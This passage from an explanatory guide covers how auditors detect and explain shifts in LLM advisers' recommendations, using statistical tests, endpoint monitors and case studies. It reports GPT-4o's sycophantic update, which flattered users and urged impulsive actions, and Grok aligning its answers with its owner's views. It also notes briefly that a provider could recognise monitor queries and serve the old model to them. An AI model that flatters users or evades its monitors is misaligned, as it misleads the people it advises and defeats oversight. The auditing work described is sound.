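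Some advertising is separate from the advice. ChatGPT, for example, shows ads below its answer, according to an audit cited by Pouryousef and colleagues. An auditor can compare answers to the same question with and without an ad underneath, and test whether the advertiser's product appears in the answer more often when the ad is shown.

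## How is a shift in choices detected?

To detect a shift in an adviser's choices, the auditor runs the same scenarios again and compares the two decision vectors. A single audit describes the adviser only as it was when the auditor queried it. The company behind the adviser may later replace the model, as Google did during the mock-shop study. Advice can also change while the model's name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) found a significantly different pattern of bias in a model called under the same identifier a year later.

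The auditor has to keep everything else constant, including the wordings, the order of the options, the system prompt, the temperature and the software that codes the replies. If the auditor switches to better coding software, it has to recode the old replies too, so it should store the full text of every reply.

### The distance between two decision vectors

The auditor again compares choices scenario by scenario, because the high-fee fund's total share of recommendations could stay at 54 per cent even if those recommendations shifted from young clients to old ones.

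Suppose an adviser chooses among three hotels in one scenario, with these choice shares:

| | First date (p) | Second date (q) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Hotel B | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Hotel C | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)| = ½ (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15.

This means that at least 15 in every 100 travellers now get a different recommendation.

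The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both sets of shares with their average, m(a) = (p(a) + q(a))/2:

JS = √( ½ Σ p(a) log₂(p(a)/m(a)) + ½ Σ q(a) log₂(q(a)/m(a)) ).

It is 0.13 for the three hotels. Both distances are 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the adviser's choices at the two dates have no option in common.

The two measures differ most when an option appears or disappears. If an option's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent in a two-option scenario, the total variation distance is 0.05 and the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.04. If the share rises from 0 to 5 per cent, the total variation distance is still 0.05, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.16. An auditor would therefore prefer Jensen–Shannon distance for detecting when a model starts to make a recommendation it never made before, such as reporting an impaired pilot. Total variation is easier to explain to a regulator.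 With either measure, the auditor averages the distances over all scenarios to get one number for the audit.

### Telling a shift from noise

Two samples of replies from an unchanged adviser rarely give exactly the same shares. If the adviser picks each of two funds half the time, and the auditor collects 50 replies at each date, the average distance between the two samples is about 0.08. The auditor therefore can't interpret a measured distance without knowing how large it would be if the adviser hadn't changed.

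The permutation test described earlier for edited prompts can also detect a shift over time if it compares two dates instead of two prompts. Suppose an adviser recommended the high-fee fund in 10 of 20 replies in March and in 16 of 20 in June, a distance of 0.30. Of all the possible ways to split the 40 replies into two groups of 20, 9.6 per cent give a distance of 0.30 or more. With so few replies, even a jump from 50 to 80 per cent could easily be due to chance.

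With many scenarios, the program again shuffles replies only within each scenario, and the test uses the average distance. Shuffling is valid only if replies from the two dates are interchangeable when the adviser hasn't really changed. They may not be if an adviser's answers vary from day to day, for example because the provider spreads requests over different hardware. The auditor can check for this by running the audit twice in the first week and comparing the two runs with the same test. If the test shows a shift, the auditor should spread each round of queries over several days and shuffle whole days instead of single replies.

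### Many small changes or one large one

An auditor who tests 100 scenarios separately at the 5 per cent level will get at least one false alarm from an unchanged adviser in more than 99 per cent of audits. The simplest remedy is again to divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). Each scenario then has to reach a p-value of 0.0005. (With 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the program needs at least 1,999.)

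This correction makes small changes very hard to detect. Suppose an update moves the choice share by 8 percentage points in all 100 scenarios, up in half and down in the other half. Every share starts at 50 per cent, and the auditor has 50 replies per scenario from each date. The corrected tests would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant change in even one of the scenarios.

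A single joint test on the average distance would detect the update more than 90% of the time. Without a change, the average distance over 100 scenarios would be about 0.080 and rarely exceed 0.090. With the update, it would be about 0.104. No single scenario provides convincing evidence, but the average combines the evidence from all 100. The measured distance is larger than the true distance of 0.08 because it includes noise, so the auditor should compare it with the shuffled average, not zero.

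A joint test is much worse than separate tests at detecting a concentrated change. If the update moves one scenario from 50 to 90 per cent and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the separate tests would detect it roughly three times in four, but the joint test only about one time in eight. Since the auditor doesn't know which kind of change to expect, it makes sense to run both and allow each a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent.

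Another joint test works with the p-values of the separate tests. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used the Cauchy combination, which turns J p-values into one:

T = (1/J) Σ tan(π(½ − p_j)), p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The Cauchy combination of five p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 is 0.005, so the combined p-value stays low when one result is strong and the other four are uninformative. But five p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.05, even though five such results are much stronger evidence than one. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, would give 0.0009 if the tests were independent. The Cauchy combination therefore suits an auditor who expects a change in a few scenarios, while a sum of distances or logarithms suits one who expects a change spread across many.

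### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Checking an adviser repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor draws a new sample each week and tests it at the 5 per cent level, an unchanged adviser has a 93 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. Adding the new replies to the old ones and testing the growing total lowers this risk but does not remove it. Ten tests of this kind produce at least one false alarm about 19 per cent of the time, and an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get one.

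Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, tried this by applying the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 new replies from models that had not changed. The false-alarm rate was 8.3 per cent for two models and zero for a third. Each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3 per cent is two false alarms for each of those two models. The experiment illustrates the problem but gives only a rough measure of its size.

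The Bonferroni correction would also work here, but the auditor would have to decide in advance how many checks to make. With weekly checks for a year, each check would need a p-value below 0.001 to count as evidence of a shift. With testing by betting, the auditor doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance.

### Betting against the old choice share

In testing by betting, the auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the adviser has changed. The odds are fair if it hasn't, so the wealth can grow steadily only if the adviser's choices have changed.

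Suppose the adviser used to recommend the high-fee fund in half of all queries, and the auditor suspects that the share is now 0.60. Before each new reply, the auditor bets on that suspicion. If the adviser recommends the high-fee fund, the wealth is multiplied by 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. If it recommends the other fund, the factor is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. As long as the true share is still 0.50, the average factor is

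0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1,

so the auditor gains nothing on average.

The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that an unchanged adviser ever pushes the wealth that high is at most 1/20, however long the auditor continues. If the probability were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 20 would end with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every reply and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

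The speed of detection depends on how fast the logarithm of the wealth grows. If the true share is now 0.60, the average growth per query is

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201.

The alarm sounds when the log of the wealth reaches ln 20 = 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.0201, or 150 queries. If the share has risen only to 0.55, the same calculation gives −0.0001, so the wealth does not tend to grow. It could still reach 20 by chance. This would happen within 500 queries in about half of such audits, but in nearly a quarter the alarm would still not have sounded after 3,000.

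A more cautious bet on 0.55 uses the factors 1.1 and 0.9. The table shows roughly how many queries each bet needs.

| True share now | Bet on 0.60 | Bet on 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 150 | 200 |
| 0.55 | no steady growth | 600 |

The cautious bet does nearly as well when the change is large and is far more reliable when the change is small. The auditor can also divide the starting wealth among several bets, including some that the share has fallen, and add up the results. If half the wealth is bet on 0.60 and half on 0.40, a true share of 0.60 would set off the alarm after about 180 queries instead of 150, because the winning half has to grow to 40 times its starting amount.

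These calculations assume that the old share is exactly 0.50. If 0.50 was an estimate from a sample and the true share was 0.52, the average factor for the bet on 0.60 would be 1.008 instead of 1. Wealth would then grow on average even if the adviser had not changed, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The auditor can avoid this by betting on the difference between old and new replies.

### A test that learns how to bet

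Richter and colleagues built such a test for language models in general. It needs a score function, which gives every reply a number between 0 and 1. In their main experiments the number measured toxicity, but for advice it could be 1 for the high-fee fund and 0 for the low-fee fund. The test sends each prompt to both the old and the new version of the model and multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

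where b is the score of the old version's reply and b′ that of the new one's. The function φ is a small neural network that determines the bet. After each batch of prompts, it trains on all the scores so far to find the bet that would have made the wealth grow fastest, and the test uses this bet on the next batch. Because the network never sees the replies it is about to bet on, the game stays fair. Its output always lies between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative.

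With the two funds and ε = 0, suppose the old share is 0.50 and the new one 0.60. The best bet multiplies the wealth by 1.2 when only the new version picks the high-fee fund, by 0.8 when only the old one does, and by 1 when they agree. They agree half the time, so detection takes about 300 prompts, or 600 queries, even if the network starts with the best bet. It would take fewer queries if the old share were known. If the old version is no longer available, the auditor has to use stored replies, each only once.

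The tolerance ε lets the auditor ignore small changes. Dividing by e^ε shrinks the wealth slightly at every step, so only a large enough change can overcome this loss. For changes within the tolerance, the probability of a false alarm stays below the chosen level no matter when the auditor stops. Richter and colleagues also prove that the test will eventually detect a larger change if the network learns a bet that makes the wealth grow fast enough.

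In the two-fund example, the best bet increases the wealth by about 1 per cent per prompt. An auditor who set ε to 0.03 to ignore changes of up to 3 percentage points would shrink the wealth by 3 per cent per prompt and would usually miss the 10-point change too. Auditors should therefore test a tolerance on simulated shifts of known size before relying on it.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to undo their safety training, saved ten versions of each during the process, and tested whether toxicity had changed. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance for small changes, the test detected a change in almost 80 per cent of runs even for the versions closest to the original Llama 3 model. It needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

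The researchers also retrained Llama 3 on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. They set the tolerance by measuring how much the toxicity scores moved when they changed only the sampling settings, such as the temperature. All five retrained versions exceeded this tolerance, and the test detected every one. The most toxic version, whose training tasks included describing computer code in words, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An update can evidently affect behaviour that its developers did not intend to change.

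The three models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the model, but the number of prompts needed to detect a shift does, so we can't infer from these results how many prompts a current adviser would need.

The experiments also did not involve choices between options. The test needs careful adapting for such choices because its network receives only the scores, not the scenarios. If an update made the adviser recommend the high-fee fund more often to young clients and less often to old ones, the overall distribution of scores might stay the same, and the test would miss the change. One solution is to give a reply a score of 1 if it picks the option chosen most often for that scenario in an earlier sample. Another is to bet on each scenario separately and average the wealths, which preserves the guarantee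 but weakens the evidence from a change spread across many scenarios.

### Monitors that react to any change in the model

A full audit takes thousands of queries, too many to repeat every hour. Several methods use fewer queries, none of them requests for advice, to check whether the model behind an endpoint (the address to which customers send their queries) has changed in any way.

The cheapest method is log-probability tracking, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Some providers return each token with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens at that point. The monitor sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records these numbers. They fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the monitor averages each token's value over several requests, takes the mean absolute difference between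 the averages from two periods, and applies a permutation test. Most updates change all of a model's parameters, so even a meaningless prompt is usually enough to detect an update. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Two alternatives that compare written answers would cost $146 and $332.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, almost all of which served open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. Their threshold was very high, at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, so they may have missed smaller changes. The suspected changes remain unconfirmed. Two of the four providers they asked did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, though one of these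 said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same answer every time, but on a border input it switches between the two tokens, and a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie. To find border inputs, the monitor sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It then collects 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and three replies to each at every later check. The alarm depends on the total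 variation distance between the baseline replies and the later ones.

About three-quarters of the 131 endpoints in the study had at least one border input. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and about 50 cents for the cheaper models that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model.

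If an update adds 0.4 to the log-odds that an adviser recommends the high-fee fund, the fund's share of recommendations rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one scenario, but only from 95 to 96.6 per cent in another. A shift is therefore easiest to detect in scenarios where the adviser's choices are split about evenly, but these scenarios exaggerate how much of the advice has changed. An audit also needs clear-cut scenarios, because a change in those is usually more serious.

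Behavioural fingerprints are a more expensive alternative. The monitoring system of Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into an embedding. For each prompt it calculates the energy distance between the old replies X and the new replies Y,

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

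which is the average distance between replies from different dates, counted twice, minus the average distances between replies from the same date. It adds up these values over all prompts and applies one permutation test to the sum, so a diffuse change can register. It then combines the evidence from successive checks with e-values, which are closely related to the wealth in a betting test. Running it every four hours would take 4,800 requests a day.

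In controlled trials, the system detected a new model, a new version and a more compressed copy at the next check. A small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored one open-weight model, Kimi K2, at several providers. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while nearly every check at another provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm.

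The fingerprinting method of Miao and colleagues looks most like an audit of choices. It is meant to catch resellers that charge for one model and deliver another. The auditor asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, then compares how often it picks each option with results from a trusted endpoint for the same model. A check takes 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The trusted reference takes another 5,000 requests, but the auditor can reuse it. Across 16 models, the method clearly separated nearly all of the 240 possible substitutions from honest service.

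| Monitor | What it needs | Cost | Results in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border inputs | text at temperature zero | $2.20 a year, hourly | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |
| Behavioural fingerprints | text | 800 requests per check | large differences between providers of one model |
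| Choice fingerprints | text and a trusted reference | up to $0.048 per check | not yet tested on real resellers |

### Why an alarm is not evidence of different advice

A monitor that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also react to many changes that don't affect advice. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system reported a change at the provider Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. In one of the 37 cases from log-probability tracking, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. A saver asking about two funds would probably not have noticed either change.

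Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's settings can also trigger an alarm, even when the model itself stays the same. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer directly, or to answer in lower case, their test reported a mismatch at least 99 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and still passed at least 69 per cent of checks after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. These are false alarms for someone checking whether a reseller delivers the right model. An auditor of advice should be less quick to dismiss them, because a new system prompt can change what an adviser recommends, and only a test of the recommendations can show whether it has.

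A monitor can also miss changes. If a bank builds an adviser on a commercial model, a monitor that queries the model directly can't detect a change in the bank's system prompt or in the product data it supplies. The monitor has to query the adviser through the service customers use, but few consumer services return log-probabilities or let users set the temperature. The log-probability study compared each day with the one before, so a slow drift could have continued for months without triggering an alarm. A provider could also recognise the monitor's queries and keep answering them with the old model.

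### Using a monitor to trigger the audit

Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that prompts a more thorough investigation, which for an adviser would be a full audit of its choices. The endpoints they tracked changed 0.86 times a year on average. At that rate, an auditor who ran the full audit after every alarm and once a quarter would need about five audits a year instead of 52 weekly ones. The quarterly audits cover changes that log-probability tracking can't detect. At an endpoint like DeepInfra's, where the alarm hardly ever stops, it is useless as a trigger and the auditor has to rely on the schedule.

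After an alarm, the auditor repeats the original scenarios and applies the joint test to check whether any choices have shifted. The corrected tests for single scenarios then show where. Because every audit is another chance of a false alarm, the auditor should divide the significance level among the audits planned for the year or carry a betting test's wealth over from one audit to the next. The auditor should report the size of the shift as well as the p-value, since with enough queries even a change of half a percentage point becomes statistically significant.

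If the audit finds no shift, the auditor can reset the monitor to compare future replies with those of the current model. But the decision vector from the original audit should remain the baseline for the advice. An auditor who replaced it after every update could approve ten successive shifts of 2 points, each too small to detect, and never notice that the high-fee fund's share had risen from 50 to 70 per cent.

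## What caused a shift, and how long does an audit stay valid?

A statistical test can establish that an adviser's choices have shifted, but it doesn't identify the cause. If a bank's adviser starts recommending the high-fee fund more often, the bank needs to know the cause to decide whether to call the model's provider, restore last month's system prompt or check its own software. The cause also affects how long the old audit remains useful, because some changes are announced with a date and others aren't.

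### Six possible causes

An adviser's recommendations can shift when the provider releases a new version of the model with different weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. The recommendations also depend on how the provider runs the model, which instructions and documents the model receives, and who asks. The audit itself can produce an apparent shift.

| Possible cause | Example | How to test it |
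|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the provider trains a new version | query the old and new versions on the same day |
| Serving | the provider changes its hardware, safety filters or default settings | compare with the same model at another host, if there is one |
| System prompt | the bank adds an instruction about its own funds | rerun the audit with the old prompt |
| Retrieved documents | a search returns different pages about a fund | replay the documents saved at the first audit |
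| Users | more clients with a high tolerance for risk ask for advice | compare clients of the same type |
| The audit | the auditor adopts new software for coding replies | recode the old replies, and audit a model that can't have changed |

For the last test, the auditor can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own computer and include it in every audit as a control. If the adviser's high-fee share rises by 12 points between two dates and the control's rises by 2, changes in the audit itself probably account for about 2 of the 12 points.

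Facchini divides provider-side changes into two kinds. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider serves it differently. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and customers who still use the old name may not notice the change.

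### Two companies that explained what happened

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, which is a serious fault in an adviser. The model's name stayed the same, and OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

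*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI explained more fully that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

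The tests before release had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

The new model caused the fault, but the first repair changed the system prompt. OpenAI finished rolling out the model on Friday 25 April, changed the prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An auditor who spread 1,000 queries over that week would have averaged results from the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different prompt.

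xAI traced its best-known incidents of 2025 to instructions instead of training. On 14 May, its chatbot Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" on the social network X, even when someone had asked about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every alteration.

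In July, Grok made pro-Hitler remarks. xAI blamed an update to software upstream of the chatbot, which it described as independent of the language model. NDTV reported that the update was active for 16 hours and exposed Grok to extremist posts, which it then mirrored. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), xAI said it had used "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the instructions responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes, so this was a counterfactual test with full access to the system. The tests pointed to three lines of instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering.

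Retrieved documents caused a problem in the same month. Another post by Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked "What do you think?", searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the topic to align itself with the company. An auditor who saved only the questions and answers would have had no record of those searches.

These explanations come from the companies, and outsiders couldn't rerun the tests behind them. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed in July was missing from its published prompt history, so an auditor who relied on that history would have wrongly ruled out that change. Audits could also easily have missed the 16-hour episode, since a brief audit at a random time each week would have had about a one-in-ten chance of falling within it.

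### Dividing a shift between the model and the prompt

Suppose a bank's provider releases a new model in the same month that the bank rewrites its system prompt, and the high-fee fund's share of recommendations rises from 30 to 42 per cent. The bank has to audit all four combinations of old and new model with old and new prompt to work out how much of the 12-point rise came from each change.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
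|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 33% |
| New model | 36% | 42% |

If the bank starts from the old versions and changes the model first, the model adds 6 points and the prompt then adds another 6. If it changes the prompt first, the prompt adds 3 points and the model 9. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out what a group earns together, averages over the possible orders:

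model: (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5 points
prompt: (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5 points.

The order matters because the two changes interact. Separately they add 6 and 3 points, which makes 9, but together they add 12. The Shapley value gives each change half of the extra 3 points, but that equal split is only an accounting convention. A bank that wants to repair the adviser should use the table instead. Restoring only the old prompt would lower the share to 36 per cent, and restoring only the old model would lower it to 33.

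With 1,000 independent replies for each combination, the standard error of each contribution is 1.5 points, so both are clearly above zero. But they differ by 3 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the bank couldn't be confident that the model mattered more than the prompt. It would need about 4,000 replies per combination to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

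The number of combinations doubles with each additional cause, from 4 for two causes to 64 for six. Testing one change at a time takes fewer tests, but it can miss problems that changes cause together. OpenAI thinks the problem with its GPT-4o update arose from a combination of changes that had looked beneficial separately.

The bank can run these four audits only while the old model is still available. Once the provider retires it, the bank can't add to the results it has already recorded in the top row of the table, and it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt. If the provider announces a retirement, the bank should audit the old and new models side by side before the old one is withdrawn.

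### What the vendor trains and what the customer configures

A similar comparison can separate the values a vendor trains into a model from the adjustments a customer makes. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained the base version only to continue text, then trained the instruct version further to follow instructions and respect values such as safety and honesty. The paper also includes GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose vendors don't release a version without this further training.

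Each model faced 20 business decisions. In one, tests at a food company show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either continue production and monitor it or halt production and find the source. In every decision, one option fitted the values that AI companies publish, in this case halting production, and the other served the organisation's commercial aims. Park asked each question neutrally, then again with a sentence or two about shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, of the kind a customer might put in its own prompt. Each model answered each version 50 times.

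| Model | Decisions in which it favoured the vendor's values when asked neutrally | How often added pressure reversed this |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama instruct | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Park concludes that the vendor's training makes a model much less able to change its recommendation. The reversal rates exaggerate this effect because the two Llama models chose differently even without pressure. In the decisions that count towards the table, the base model chose the option that fitted the vendor's values 58 per cent of the time when asked neutrally and 43 per cent under pressure. The instruct model went from 92 to 82 per cent. Those are falls of about 0.6 and 0.9 in log-odds, so the instruct model responded to pressure at least as strongly. The comparison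 is rough because the averages cover different sets of decisions, but it suggests that training mainly made the model more likely to choose that option when asked neutrally.

Training also changed whose interests came first. In a second experiment, the Llama models ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions. The base model put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers first 8 per cent of the time. For the instruct model, the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. The instruct model weighted the five interests almost as unequally as the base model did, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another instead of balancing them.

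Park argues that better prompting can't remove the vendor's limits. A sentence or two of business pressure is a weak test of that claim. In the mock shop described earlier, a single instruction to prioritise price made GPT-4.1's price coefficient almost six times as large. Park's advice to rerun the tests at every model update is easier to accept, because an update can move the starting point, and a prompt that produced the right balance with the old model may not do so with the new one.

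### When the clients change

A company that monitors real conversations instead of repeating fixed scenarios can see a shift even if the adviser treats every type of client almost as before. Suppose the company divides clients into cautious and bold groups and records how often the adviser recommends the high-fee fund to each.

| | Cautious clients | Bold clients | Client mix (cautious/bold) | Overall |
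|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 20% | 60% | 70/30 | 32% |
| Second date | 24% | 64% | 50/50 | 44% |

If only the mix had changed, the overall share would have been

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 per cent.

So 8 of the 12 points come from the mix and the other 4 from the adviser. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of decomposition in 1955 to compare rates between populations with different compositions.

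The order of the two steps makes no difference here because both rates rose by 4 points. If only the rate for bold clients had risen, from 60 to 70 per cent, the overall share would have gone from 32 to 45 per cent. The adviser's part would then be 3 points with the old mix of clients and 5 with the new one. The company could average the two to get 4, as with the model and the prompt.

An audit with fixed scenarios would find only the 4-point change. That correctly shows whether the adviser has changed, but it misses that 12 more clients in every 100 now get a recommendation for the high-fee fund. If that fund is a poor choice for bold clients too, the company has a growing problem that the adviser's latest update didn't cause.

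The split also depends on how the company sorts its clients. If the clients it classed as bold at the second date were bolder than those at the first, the adviser's rate for them could rise without any change in how it treats a given person. The calculation would then wrongly count the rise as a change in the adviser.

### One model name, thirteen months

Outside auditors usually know much less about the systems they audit than OpenAI or xAI did about their own. Facchini, at the Technical University of Munich, audited commercial models on three dates. Each model played a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a start-up, and decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in.

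The main pitch, for an AI language-learning tool, stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. The six universities formed three pairs, each with an elite and a less prestigious university in the same country: Harvard and Utah, Oxford and Sussex, and Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model judged every one of the 216 name and university combinations 25 times, making 5,400 decisions.

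Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. A third round on 18 and 19 October 2026 covered six models and added five pitches from other industries, which brought the total to 248,400 decisions.

By the second date, only one of the four original models, GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way. Facchini had called it by the dated identifier gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which is meant to denote a fixed version. The prompt files from the two dates are byte-for-byte identical, so a change in wording can't explain a change in the results.

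The table shows nine effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations. The effects of origin compare each group with White American founders, and the effects of the university's country compare each country with the United States.

| Effect | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
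| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The overall pattern of the nine effects changed over the year (joint test, p = 0.005). The advantage of a French name disappeared. The premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, on an average investment of roughly €120,000. Nearly all of that decline came from the American pair, where the gap between Harvard and Utah shrank from about €29,000 to €18,000. Facchini analyzed the pairs separately only as an exploratory check.

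The evidence that any single effect changed is weaker. If the 5,400 decisions are treated as independent, four of the nine changes (for elite universities, French names, universities in China and universities in the UK) are significant after correction for multiple testing. But the decisions reuse the same 36 names, with only six for each origin. When Facchini tested whether the changes would hold for other names, none was significant after correction, and the clearest, for French names, had a corrected p-value of 0.13. The audit is therefore evidence that GPT-4.1's overall pattern changed, but it doesn't establish which effects changed.

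Even the joint result calls for some caution. Its p-value matches that of a standard F-test, and such tests tend to overstate significance when they cover nine effects and only 36 names. Facchini used simulation to get more reliable p-values for the single effects, and the same method could work for the joint test.

The October round measured how much GPT-4.1 varied over five weeks, and no effect changed detectably. For elite universities, French names, Han Chinese names and British universities, the change over the year was at least four times as large as the change over five weeks. For female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the two changes were similar in size, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the change over the year. One repetition isn't enough to measure that variation well.

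Other models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's premium for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations over the same five weeks, and the rise remained significant in the stricter test by name. In euros, the premium almost doubled from about €37,000. The provider reported the same model version on both dates. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but the change was not significant in the stricter test. Its premium had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini interprets this as instability rather than drift.

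### Successors with a different pattern

Facchini also compared the four original models with the ones their developers offered in September 2026. The table shows how much more a founder from an elite university received on average, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Original and successor | Premium, original | Premium, successor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 |
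| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and Mistral Large 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

In all four pairs, a joint test showed that the nine effects differed between the two models. Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day, so a year of other changes may have contributed to the differences in the other pairs. After correction across all the pairs, the premium for elite universities differed significantly only between the two DeepSeek models.

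In DeepSeek's newer model, the premium shifted from the amount given towards the decision to fund. The older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The newer model funded them 33 points more often but gave only €9,000 more. A rule based only on the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded an improvement.

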